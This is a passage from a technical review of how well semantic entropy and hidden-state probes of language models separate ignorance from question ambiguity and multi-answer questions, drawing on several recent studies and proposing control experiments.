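*MAQA* reaches a milder conclusion, although the triplets come from its questions. The uncertainty measures it tested were somewhat less accurate on multi-answer questions, but entropy and agreement among responses still predicted errors fairly well. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random correct answer as more certain than a random wrong one. On general-knowledge questions, entropy's AUROC fell from 0.75 for single-answer questions to 0.68 for multi-answer ones, averaged over six models. The AUROC for agreement among five responses fell only from 0.81 to 0.79, averaged over five models.

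Much of the difference comes from the task, because *MAQA* questions require all the correct answers at once. A model that has learned the full list can give the same list every time. When Llama-3-8B listed the members of the Ivy League five times, the lists were nearly identical and agreement was 0.83. When it named the actresses who voiced the muses in Disney's *Hercules*, the lists varied widely, agreement was 0.19 and almost every name was wrong. Disagreement was a good sign of ignorance in both cases. If the question had required only one member of the Ivy League, the model could have answered Harvard in one sample and Yale in the next, even though it had learned the full list.

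*MAQA*'s entropy also differs from semantic entropy. It measures the spread over possible next tokens at the start of each list item, so the correct items still compete for probability. As the number of correct answers grew, the probability of the top candidate fell, while the combined probability of the top five stayed about the same. *MAQA* interprets this to mean that a model ranks the answers internally, and that this ranking keeps the entropy informative.

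*MAQA* also used a separate set of single-answer questions rather than rewriting the multi-answer ones, so subject matter may explain some of the gap. For the agreement measure, *MAQA* counted a response as correct if more than half of its items were right, which is more lenient than the grading in the triplet study.

The two results are therefore compatible. Agreement is a reasonable guide when the user wants the complete list, but semantic entropy can still be unreliable when the user wants only one item from it. Semantic entropy probes learn from samples of the single-item kind, in which each response usually contains one answer.

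*MAQA* also includes one comparison with ambiguous questions, taken from AmbigQA, a set of Google queries for which annotators wrote out the possible readings and the answer to each. With Llama-3-8B, the AUROC of entropy fell from 0.81 to 0.70 between single- and multi-answer questions on *MAQA*, but only from 0.79 to 0.76 between the corresponding parts of AmbigQA. *MAQA* attributes the smaller fall to the model's tendency to choose one reading. Asked for several answers to "Which religion has the highest population in Africa?", the model gave "Christians" and "Christiany", although different sources and years support different answers.

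### A missing detail

The triplet study shows the same tendency on a larger scale. The five models gave 2,695 replies to underspecified questions, and only 23 of those replies asked for clarification or otherwise declined to commit. Goloburda and colleagues explain that a model often settles on one interpretation and answers it consistently, so token probabilities are high and the samples agree. Their plots for Gemma show lower uncertainty on underspecified questions than on clear questions that the model got wrong.

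They describe this as the opposite of what happens with several valid answers, where output variability inflates the scores. Ambiguous input deflates the scores relative to those for wrong answers, but underspecified questions may still score higher than clear questions that the model answers correctly.

The PRR figures imply that underspecified questions usually have higher semantic entropy than correctly answered ones. GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification, so all 539 of its replies to underspecified questions counted as wrong, along with 28 wrong answers to single-answer questions. Underspecified questions thus made up 95% of the errors in the mixed set. If semantic entropy had been no higher on them than on correctly answered questions, its PRR would have been close to zero rather than 0.389. Removing a detail therefore tends to raise semantic entropy, but often not to the level seen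 when a model is guessing.

The near absence of clarifying questions is weaker evidence than it looks. Goloburda and colleagues describe the replies as uninstructed, but their prompt asked for one short sentence containing only the answer, with no introduction or explanation. That left the model little room to ask which region the user meant. It could behave quite differently in an ordinary conversation.

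The wording of the questions is also unusual. "That region" refers to something missing, as if the question had been cut out of a conversation, whereas someone who asks when *The Office* ended probably thinks the question is complete. Some of GPT-5's rewrites removed so much that only "Who said that?" remained, and others left too much in. The annotators edited 218 of the 592 questions and rejected 26 more.

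The choice of judge is a smaller concern. GPT-5 both wrote the questions and graded the replies, but a human annotator who graded 50 replies per model for each question type agreed with its grades at least 98% of the time. That check would not reveal correct answers missing from the reference lists.

*CLAIM* (2026), which describes a system for deciding when to ask a clarifying question, also reports that some queries lack essential information but still get consistent answers, and that others have high answer entropy but can be answered under reasonable assumptions. The system therefore combines an entropy threshold with a language model's judgement of whether the query is complete.

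*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) extends the observation to reasoning models, which were not included in the triplet study. Given a geometry problem with missing premises, the models assumed a standard set-up, chose the radius themselves and kept calculating with low entropy. After training to abstain in such cases, their entropy was higher, particularly at the words describing what was missing. The example shows how a familiar type of problem can lead a model to fill a gap with confidence, although this was next-token entropy, and entropy across sampled answers might behave somewhat differently.

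### Questions that people really asked

Rewriting questions makes ambiguity easy to control, but a probe will mostly be used on questions that nobody made ambiguous on purpose. For those questions, varied answers are only weakly linked to ambiguity.

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, were among the first to examine whether variation in a model's sampled answers can identify ambiguous questions. They drew ten answers per question from Google's PaLM model at a temperature of 0.5 and compared them as strings, without grouping them by meaning. One measure, repetition, was the share of samples that matched the model's greedy answer. The other, diversity, depended on how many different answers appeared. They tested these measures and several kinds of prompt as ways to predict which AmbigQA questions the annotators had marked as ambiguous. The best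 method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for labelling every question ambiguous.

Repetition was much better at predicting whether an answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.830 on unambiguous questions and 0.821 on AmbigQA, while the probability that the model assigned to its answer fell from 0.843 to 0.731. This seems to contradict the triplet study, in which every method did worse once underspecified questions were included. Different grading rules explain most of the conflict. Cole and colleagues accepted the answer to any valid reading, so a model that consistently answered one reading was right. Goloburda and colleagues would have marked the same reply wrong because it did not ask for clarification. The better rule depends on whether the user would be satisfied with an answer to the reading the model picked.

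Cole and colleagues also had the model state its interpretation of an ambiguous question before answering. Under a stricter rule that required the answer to match that interpretation, repetition still reached 0.812.

Later measurements also showed that varied answers are a poor sign of ambiguity. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, a 2023 paper that tested the same two measures, reports AUROCs of 0.59 for repetition and 0.58 for diversity. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested semantic entropy itself with Llama-3.1-8B. It separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.54 on AmbigQA and 0.56 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. On a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark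 Ages?", its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

Some of this weakness may come from the labels. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under one reading. By that definition, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous, since Tbilisi and Atlanta are the capitals of different places, but "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, since "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" are all true together. They found 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous but that are unambiguous by this definition. One asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and its listed answers give the same location as a peak, a state and a country.

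Answers that vary in detail can raise semantic entropy even when the question is clear and the model knows the answer. For example, "Rome" and "Italy" would go into separate groups, just as "Leeds" and "England" do.

Cole and colleagues suggest that ambiguity is hard to detect partly because nearly every question is ambiguous to some degree. Someone who asks "Where is the world cup going to be?" usually wants to know the host country, but a fan who lives in that country may want to know the host cities. Whether the question needs clarifying depends on who asks it, and a measure based only on the model's answers doesn't include that information.

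### What this means for a probe's training labels

Semantic entropy labels are wrong in two directions as a measure of ignorance. A multi-answer question gets a high label when the model alternates between correct answers, so it looks like a knowledge gap. An underspecified question often gets a low label because the model keeps answering the same reading, so it looks like a clear question that the model can answer. A probe that predicted these labels accurately would mistake the question about the two princesses for a knowledge gap and miss the ambiguity in the *Office* question.

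Neither error is certain for a given question. A chat model that strongly favours one answer may name Elsa every time, and samples for the *Office* question may split between 2013 and 2003. Underspecified questions tend to score between correct answers and guesses, so moving the threshold between "low" and "high" could change many of their labels.

Like Natural Questions, the TriviaQA training set contains many ambiguous questions, about 16% according to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, who labeled the data with a Qwen model. If training on Natural Questions does teach probes to give ambiguous questions high scores, the effect is probably weak, because on AmbigQA, which draws on the same queries, an ambiguous question has higher semantic entropy than a clear one only 54% of the time (AUROC 0.54). The larger problem is probably that many underspecified questions enter the training set with a "low"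 label and teach the probe nothing about the missing detail.

Semantic entropy labels are also less informative about errors when questions are ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues sorted questions by predicted ambiguity. When ambiguity was low, there were few errors at low semantic entropy and many at high semantic entropy. When ambiguity was high, the error rate was similar whether semantic entropy was low or high.

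These consequences for probes are still inferred from the labels. Goloburda and colleagues left out methods that read hidden states, and the *MAQA* experiments used only output probabilities and responses. A probe would have to be run on questions with several known answers to find out whether it reproduces the errors in its labels.

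## How uncertainty probes behave on questions with several answers

Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes and tested them on four standard question sets. They didn't record which questions had several correct answers, but their experiments still give some idea of what the probes respond to.

The probes predicted semantic entropy fairly well. They distinguished high from low entropy at the last token of a short answer with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the question set. Scores rose towards the later layers. With sentence-length answers, they more often peaked in the middle layers, probably because the last layers mainly determine the next word, which may have little to do with the meaning of the whole answer. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise through the layers for a small Qwen model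 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. HotpotQA's easy, medium and hard labels barely predicted how many different answers the model gave, so the probe presumably used something more specific than the official difficulty.

### Signs of sensitivity to knowledge and to question type

Kossen and colleagues tested whether their probe was relying on accidental features of the questions by changing what the model could know while keeping the questions the same. TriviaQA supplies a passage with each question that makes the answer easy to find, and researchers usually leave it out. Adding the passage raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although the probe had been trained only on prompts without passages.

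The questions had not changed, so a probe that recognised only the type of question could not have produced this result. This is good evidence that the probe is sensitive to missing knowledge. But the comparison was between a helpful passage and no passage, so part of the fall could be a reaction to any long text in the prompt. The passage also reduced both ignorance and entropy, so the result fits a probe that tracks either.

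The unusually high early-layer scores on BioASQ, the biomedical set, suggest that question type also affects the results. BioASQ is the only one of the four sets with many yes-or-no questions, whose semantic entropy cannot exceed 0.69 nats. Llama-2-7B is fairly inaccurate on BioASQ, and its answers to other kinds of question vary a lot, so a probe could score highly just by recognising the yes-or-no questions, as Kossen and colleagues suspect.

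*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes the same weakness in probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. If a model usually gets history questions wrong but answers questions about Abraham Lincoln correctly, a probe that has learned to recognise history questions will wrongly predict that the model will get the Lincoln questions wrong.

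The wording of a question often shows that it has several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." If a probe's training data contained many such questions, it could learn to associate "name one of" with high entropy. It would then treat ambiguity as ignorance without detecting competition between answers. If the wording was rare in training, the probe might not respond to it.

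Kossen and colleagues also used semantic entropy probes to predict wrong answers, and compared them with accuracy probes. When training and test questions came from the same set, the two probes' AUROC differed by less than 0.03 on average. On a set that neither had seen in training, semantic entropy probes scored 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model and answer length. One explanation Kossen and colleagues suggest is that accuracy probes learn which topics a model is bad at in one dataset, while semantic entropy probes detect something more general, such as a failure to recall the relevant facts. Semantic entropy probes still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

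Transfer among these four sets is a weak test for ambiguity, because high entropy usually accompanies error in all of them. Probes can also fail when the question format changes. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict correctness on open, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The probes performed clearly worse when tested on a different format from the one they were trained on. Probes on raw hidden states lost much of their advantage, possibly because they had learned task-specific biases.

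Later work has mostly assumed an answer to the ambiguity problem or avoided it. *KA2L* (2026), a method for choosing what to train a model on, treats high semantic entropy as a sign that the model has not mastered the relevant knowledge. If that is wrong for questions with several answers, the method will select facts the model already knows. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses only multiple-choice questions, to separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about meaning.

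### A benchmark with estimated answer distributions

Tomov and colleagues tested probes on questions with several answers, but they trained the probes on a different label. Their benchmark has two question sets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, made from existing collections. Each question comes with an estimate of p*, the true answer distribution.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini first picked a keyword from each question and rewrote the question to ask for one answer, so "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" The researchers then searched 65 million short passages from English Wikipedia for those containing both the keyword and a candidate answer. A passage can mention Apple and Steve Jobs without stating that Jobs founded the company, so another model, Gemma-3-12B, checked that each passage stated the fact. Each answer's share of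 the confirmed passages became its probability in p*. For the fire triangle, counts of 31, 32 and 25 for heat, fuel and oxygen gave probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

MAQA* has 468 questions and AmbigQA* has 2,553. The average entropy of p* is 1.11 nats in MAQA*, about the same as for three equally common answers, and 0.64 nats in AmbigQA*, where many questions have one dominant answer. Many AmbigQA* questions were originally underspecified, with several possible readings, but the benchmark treats them all as multi-answer questions. Tomov and colleagues dropped any question with an answer they could not find in Wikipedia, so the benchmark favours well-documented facts and may contain few questions whose answers a model does not know.

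For each question, they drew 30 answers from the model, grouped them by meaning to estimate p, and calculated the epistemic part, KL(p*‖p). Their printed formula for p weights each sampled answer by its probability, although likely answers already appear more often among the samples. If the experiments followed it literally, a true 70–30 split would become roughly 84–16, with a semantic entropy of 0.43 nats instead of 0.61.

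The probes predicted the epistemic part of the uncertainty from the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had begun to answer. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks with two hidden layers, which can learn rules that a linear probe cannot. The researchers trained each probe on two-thirds of a question set and tested it on the remaining third, rotating the thirds so that each was used once for testing.

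They scored every method by concordance, the chance that it correctly orders two questions by their epistemic uncertainty, which has the same scale as AUROC. The table compares semantic entropy (SE) with the linear probe (Lin) and the neural network (Net). "Chat" marks models that are instruction-tuned, or further trained to follow requests, and "base" marks the versions without that training.

| Model | TriviaQA SE | Lin | Net | MAQA* SE | Lin | Net | AmbigQA* SE | Lin | Net |
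|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-3-12B base | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B base | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-3-12B chat | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
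| Qwen-2.5-14B chat | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Every method did worse on questions with several answers. Semantic entropy fell from 0.73–0.91 on TriviaQA to 0.52–0.59 on MAQA*, which is close to guessing. Linear probes fell from 0.65–0.75 to 0.57–0.65 on MAQA* and 0.56–0.59 on AmbigQA*.

The fall in semantic entropy's score does not depend much on how the researchers estimated p*. The base Gemma model's concordance on MAQA* was 0.55 with counts from Wikipedia, and 0.55 and 0.53 with counts from two other text collections. Model size mattered more, as concordance rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA* between the smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, and the largest, with 27 billion. Tomov and colleagues explain that small models often don't know any of the answers, so the spread of their answers does reflect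 ignorance. Goloburda and colleagues found a matching pattern in their question triplets, where semantic entropy lost most of its value on multi-answer questions for the two strongest models.

### Do hidden states add anything to the answers?

The table in Tomov and colleagues' paper does not fully support their conclusion that probes cannot capture anything beyond what the predicted distribution p already contains.

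On MAQA*, the linear probe's concordance was 0.04 to 0.07 higher than semantic entropy's in all six models, and the neural network's was 0.02 to 0.05 higher. A concordance measured on 468 questions has a standard error of about 0.015, so any one of these gaps could be partly due to chance. Six gaps in the same direction are stronger evidence, but not as strong as six independent results, because all the models answered the same questions.

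Classification probes trained on the base models show a larger gap. These probes sorted questions by whether the epistemic part of the uncertainty was above or below 0.69 nats. For Gemma on MAQA*, both types of probe reached an AUROC of 0.69, while semantic entropy scored 0.56 and the best measure based on the model's outputs scored 0.63. Across the three base models, the classification probes scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on MAQA*, which is modest but well above chance.

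Results on AmbigQA* are more mixed. Semantic entropy beat the linear probe in all three base models, by up to 0.10, and matched or beat the neural network. In the chat versions of Gemma and Qwen, the neural network beat semantic entropy by 0.05. Semantic entropy also scored highest on the classification task for the base Gemma model, with 0.75 against 0.64 and 0.69 for the probes. Tomov and colleagues attribute the higher scores on AmbigQA* largely to questions with almost no spread in p*, which resemble ordinary trivia.

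The probes' lead on MAQA* still doesn't prove that hidden states contain more information than p, because the probes were trained on examples from the benchmark, while semantic entropy is a fixed formula. A trained predictor can learn, for instance, that low entropy can be a bad sign on questions with many correct answers. A fair test of the researchers' conclusion would train a third predictor on features of p, such as its entropy, its largest probability and the number of distinct answers. If that predictor matched the probes, hidden states would indeed add nothing on this benchmark.

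Evidence from another paper suggests that the probes add some information. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) trained probes to predict whether any of six answers to a question would be correct. The probe's AUROC was higher than that of first-token entropy by 0.15 in Llama and 0.11 in Gemma. In Qwen both scored about 0.88, but combining them raised the AUROC by 0.07 over entropy alone, so they must have contained partly different information. However, first-token entropy is a much cruder summary of the answers than p, and it separated uncertain errors from confident ones better than the probe did.

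The theoretical argument is also not clear-cut. Liang and colleagues rank hidden states above answer distributions because the model computes the distributions from the hidden states. But the model uses the hidden states of every token and layer, while a probe usually reads one vector from one layer. That vector and p could each contain information that the other lacks.

### Why the chat models are revealing

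On TriviaQA, instruction tuning lowered semantic entropy's score for Gemma from 0.91 to 0.76 and raised the linear probe's from 0.66 to 0.72. For Qwen, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.87 to 0.73, while the linear probe's rose from 0.65 to 0.75. Both improved slightly for Llama. In the chat versions of Gemma and Qwen, the neural network beat semantic entropy and every other measure based on a single model's outputs.

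The cause is that the chat models' answers vary too little. Tomov and colleagues found that the models' entropy was zero for most questions, even where several answers were correct. Semantic entropy can't rank questions that all score zero, but the probes still ranked them moderately well. The sampling settings may explain part of the lack of variety, since the researchers used each model's defaults, which can exclude unlikely words.

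This also affects what the probes had to predict. Like the model that always says Elsa, a chat model that keeps repeating one correct answer can have a high epistemic part without ever being wrong. If it always gives the correct answer y, the epistemic part on this benchmark is approximately

4.6 × (1 − p*(y)) − H(p*)

where 4.6 is −ln 0.01, from the probability assigned to each missing answer. For a model that always answers "heat" to the fire-triangle question, this comes to 1.90 nats. Nothing in this formula depends on how firmly the model knows y. It depends on how common y is among the correct answers and on how widely the others are spread.

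For many questions, the probe's target was closer to how many correct answers the model left out than to whether it knew one. A low score on that target is weak evidence that hidden states fail to represent ignorance. The probes' small lead is equally weak evidence that hidden states do represent it, since recognising questions with long answer lists would help to predict the target.

A shortage of training data is a less likely explanation for the low scores. Each MAQA* probe learned from only about 312 questions, few for a hidden state with thousands of numbers, but Srey and colleagues found that correctness probes reached useful accuracy with 128 to 256 examples and gained only modestly from more. The AmbigQA* probes had about 1,700 examples, and the linear ones still did no better than on MAQA*. The linear probes may still have fit poorly, because they were trained with default settings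 and were much weaker than semantic entropy in the base models even on TriviaQA.

### What a direct test would require

Tomov and colleagues trained their probes on epistemic uncertainty, so none of this tests semantic entropy probes on ambiguous questions. No published experiment seems to have compared the scores of a semantic entropy probe trained in the usual way on ambiguous questions the model can answer and on clear questions it cannot.

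Such an experiment would be cheap. It would use a probe trained on ordinary trivia and four groups of new questions, in which the number of correct answers and the model's knowledge vary separately:

| Group | Example | Typical semantic entropy | Score if the probe tracks entropy | Score if it tracks ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, one answer | The capital of France | Low | Low | Low |
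| Known, several answers | One princess in *Frozen* | Often high | High | Low |
| Unknown, one answer | An obscure person's birthplace | High | High | High |
| Unknown, several answers | One of that person's four children | High | High | High |

The most informative comparison is between the *Frozen* group and the birthplace group, after matching questions in pairs with nearly equal semantic entropy. If the probe separates ambiguity from ignorance no better than semantic entropy does, it will rank the birthplace question higher only half the time, for an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC near 1 would mean that the probe's score rises with ignorance and is largely unaffected by harmless variation. Below 0.5, the probe would tend to rate the *Frozen* questions as more uncertain. A probe that fails completely on the new questions would also score 0.5, so the known single-answer group is needed as a check.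 Such a probe would not rate questions like the one about France as less uncertain than the others.

The triplets from Goloburda and colleagues could supply many of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B got about 170 of the 539 single-answer questions wrong. With 170 questions in each group, chance would move an AUROC by about 0.03 either way, so a true value of 0.6 would be easy to tell from 0.5. The triplets' underspecified questions could form a fifth group, limited to those where the model knows the answer under every likely reading and its answers vary.

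The hardest step is deciding what the model knows. One wrong answer is poor evidence of a knowledge gap, because a different wording might have produced the right one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tries 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings, and counts knowledge as accessible if at least one variant of a question gets a correct answer. That rule is too generous for questions with few possible answers, since a model guessing between Leeds and Bradford would soon get one right by luck. Requiring a correct answer to most paraphrases would be safer. For the *Frozen* group, the model should also be able to give all the correct answers consistently when asked for the full list, as models could for familiar lists in *MAQA*.

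Wording also needs a control. If only the multi-answer questions contain "name one", the probe could separate the groups by that phrase. The fourth group helps because it combines the phrase with missing knowledge. A classifier trained only on the question text would show how much of the separation comes from wording and topic.

A variation on the passage experiment would test the same thing without matched pairs. The model would receive a passage that lists every correct answer in random order. For the birthplace question, ignorance and entropy should both fall, as they did on TriviaQA. For a multi-answer question about an obscure subject, ignorance should fall, but entropy may stay high because the model can still choose any answer on the list. If entropy stays high, a probe that tracks ignorance should give a low score, while one that tracks entropy should give a high score.

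## Probes trained to recognise ambiguous questions

The labels used to train a semantic entropy probe do not distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. Another approach is to train a probe on labels for whether a question lacks a detail. If this works, the probe's score could show when answers vary because the question is ambiguous rather than because the model lacks knowledge. Published probes of this type reach accuracies above 90%, but the ambiguous and clear questions in those experiments also differ in length and wording, which may explain much of that accuracy.

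### One to three neurons, about 90% accuracy

*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from AmbigQA and SituatedQA. AmbigQA pairs ambiguous questions with clearer versions, so "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" becomes "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" SituatedQA contains questions whose answers depend on a time or place, so "Who was the president in 1989?" becomes "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" The original question served as the ambiguous example and the rewrite as the clear one. The study therefore concerns underspecified questions and has no separate category for clear questions with several correct answers.

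The researchers ran each question through three chat models and averaged the hidden states of all its tokens at layer 14 into one vector. They trained a linear probe on these vectors to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, using 400 of each for training and 1,000 of each for testing.

They also looked for the numbers in the hidden state that mattered most. They call each number a neuron. After ranking the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe, they added random noise to the top few and measured how far accuracy fell. One neuron stood out in Mistral and Gemma, and three in Llama. New probes that used only those neurons did almost as well as the full ones:

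| Model | Selected neurons | AmbigQA, all neurons | AmbigQA, selected only | SituatedQA, all neurons | SituatedQA, selected only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2070 | 93.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | 90.7% | 88.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 1995 | 95.3% | 92.0% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

For comparison, methods that asked the model whether a question was ambiguous, or measured how much its entropy fell after it rewrote the question, were right at most 62% of the time.

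The same neurons stood out in both datasets, and small probes trained on one dataset worked well on the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models represent ambiguity in a compact form that is not specific to one dataset.

### What steering changed

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the selected neurons affect behaviour, the researchers added a vector to the hidden states while the model ran. They started with 200 averaged hidden states, one for each of 100 ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained and 100 clear questions it had answered. The vector was the first principal component of these states, the direction along which they varied most.

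They then applied it to 500 ambiguous questions from each collection, all of which the model had originally answered directly. The abstention rate without steering was therefore 0%. With steering, it rose to the following levels, as judged by GPT-4.1:

| Neurons changed | Mistral, AmbigQA / SituatedQA | Llama, AmbigQA / SituatedQA | Gemma, AmbigQA / SituatedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected only (1 or 3) | 18.0% / 23.8% | 52.0% / 50.4% | 13.2% / 11.6% |
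| Top 50 | 27.4% / 32.8% | 54.6% / 62.6% | 20.0% / 16.0% |
| Top 100 | 38.4% / 35.4% | 58.2% / 74.0% | 28.8% / 17.6% |
| All | 68.8% / 73.6% | 62.8% / 93.2% | 53.6% / 56.8% |

Changing the values of three neurons in Llama's hidden state made it abstain on half of the questions. In Gemma, changing the single selected neuron produced only a fifth to a quarter of the effect of the whole vector. Reversing the vector had the opposite effect. On questions where the models had originally abstained, changing the selected neurons made them answer directly in 17% to 56% of cases.

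These results show that the neurons can influence whether a model answers. They do not show that the neurons represent ambiguity, partly because the judge counted both requests for clarification and refusals for lack of information as abstention. When asked who the current prime minister of Iraq was, Gemma gave a name before steering. After steering, it replied that it had no access to real-time information, which describes a limit of its knowledge rather than an ambiguity in the question.

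The vector also came from ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained and clear questions it had answered, so it may contain a general tendency to refuse. Applying the vector to clear questions would have tested this, because a general tendency would raise abstention on them too. Zhang and colleagues did not run that test, arguing that a real system would steer the model only on questions the probe had flagged.

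They also did not steer randomly chosen neurons or use random directions for comparison. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) included such a control in its attempt to steer Qwen3-14B between types of reasoning. The chosen direction scored 40.0% on the paper's measure of success, while 20 random directions of the same size averaged 31.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.286).

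### Could the probe be measuring length?

Staliūnaitė and colleagues object that clarified questions differ systematically in surface form from the originals they are compared with. They also point out that the signal appears in early layers, which mostly process individual words and do little to work out what a question means. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy stopped rising before layer 5 in all three models, and Gemma's single neuron passed 90% by layer 2.

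The most obvious surface difference is length. Clarifying a question usually means adding words, and each of the two examples above gained two.

Which neuron the probe selected suggests how a probe could pick this up. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few numbers in a model's hidden states are about a thousand or more times larger than the typical one. These massive activations occupy the same few positions in the vector whatever the text is about. They appear on very few tokens, usually including the first, and their values hardly change from one text to another. In Mistral-7B, the position is 2070, which is the neuron that Zhang and colleagues' probe selected. For Llama-3-8B, the paper plots massive activations but doesn't name their positions in its text, so the argument here rests on Mistral.

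This explanation is an inference from the two papers, and neither tests it. Suppose a massive activation with value M appears only on the first token of a question with T tokens. Averaging over the tokens turns it into roughly M/T, so the average depends almost entirely on the number of tokens. In Llama-2-13B, where only the first token carries massive activations, the largest one has a mean of −1,278 and a standard deviation of 15 across 100 texts. Its mean becomes −106 when averaged over 12 tokens and −85 over 15. The standard deviation shrinks to about 1, so a probe that read this neuron would in effect measure the number of tokens and could easily detect a difference of three.

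Sun and colleagues group Mistral-7B with models in which punctuation, words such as "of" and "and", and sometimes the digits in dates can also carry massive activations. Clarifications often add such words and dates, for example "in 2018". *House of Cards* (2024) reports that a start-of-text token always has massive activations when placed first, and that in Mistral-7B the first full stop then no longer has them. The prompt format might therefore determine whether the neuron's average depends on length, on added prepositions and dates, or on both.

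None of this requires the model to understand the question. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fed Llama-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens, which could be meaningless and mix several languages. The first token still developed massive activations, which arose in the model's second block. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations in Mistral-7B form at layer 2. These findings are consistent with the ambiguity signal appearing in early layers.

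Massive activations could also help explain the steering results. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama-2-7B, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Fixing them at their usual values did not affect accuracy. Models depend on these activations, so changing one could alter behaviour for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

However, length alone may not explain accuracies above 90%. If the lengths in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of three words, and the averages differed by two words, the best length cut-off would classify only 63% of questions correctly. Reaching 93% would take a difference of about nine words. The rewrites would have to be much longer than the two examples suggest, or the probe would need other cues as well. Zhang and colleagues report neither the question lengths nor the accuracy of a classifier that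 uses only length, so it is unknown how much length contributes to the probe's accuracy.

Their other checks do not settle whether the probes detect ambiguity or question length. Both collections make questions clearer by adding words, so a probe that measured length would transfer between them. The researchers also ran their small probes on 1,000 TriviaQA questions to look for false alarms, and the probes labelled 89% to 99% of them clear. But quiz questions tend to be longer than search queries, so a length detector would also call most of them clear. The highest figure is a little suspicious, because it means Mistral's probe flagged only 15 questions. If about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, as Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate, a perfect detector would have flagged around 160.

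### Ambiguous questions without rewritten partners

A fairer test compares ambiguous and clear questions from the same source, both in their original wording. Staliūnaitė and colleagues did this before turning to error prediction, comparing AmbigQA queries that annotators had marked as ambiguous with those marked as clear. They also used TriviaQA and the small set of questions with conflicting evidence.

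The probes were linear and used the hidden state of the last token in the model's answer, compressed to 128 numbers. The table shows how well the probes and several measures based on the model's outputs distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones, scored by AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Signal | AmbigQA | Conflicting evidence | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, middle layer (15) | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
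| Probe, last layer | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Highest answer probability | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Logit-based score (semantic energy) | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

On AmbigQA, the probes did much better than any measure computed from the answers. This held across all five models tested, with last-layer probes scoring between 0.71 and 0.73. Hidden states therefore contain some information related to ambiguity that semantic entropy misses.

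But an AUROC of 0.73 is far below what Zhang and colleagues' results imply, even though both results come from Llama 3.1 8B and questions from AmbigQA. With equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions, an accuracy of 90.7% requires an AUROC of at least 0.81, and the AUROC would normally be well above 0.9. The rewrites are a likely reason for the gap, but the choice of tokens may also contribute. Zhang and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the question, while Staliūnaitė and colleagues used one token at the end of the answer, which may carry less information about how the question was worded.

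Even the 0.73 could come partly from subject matter. Questions about television series and sports tournaments often leave out the season or year, but questions about chemistry rarely do. A probe that recognised television and sport would score above chance without detecting missing information.

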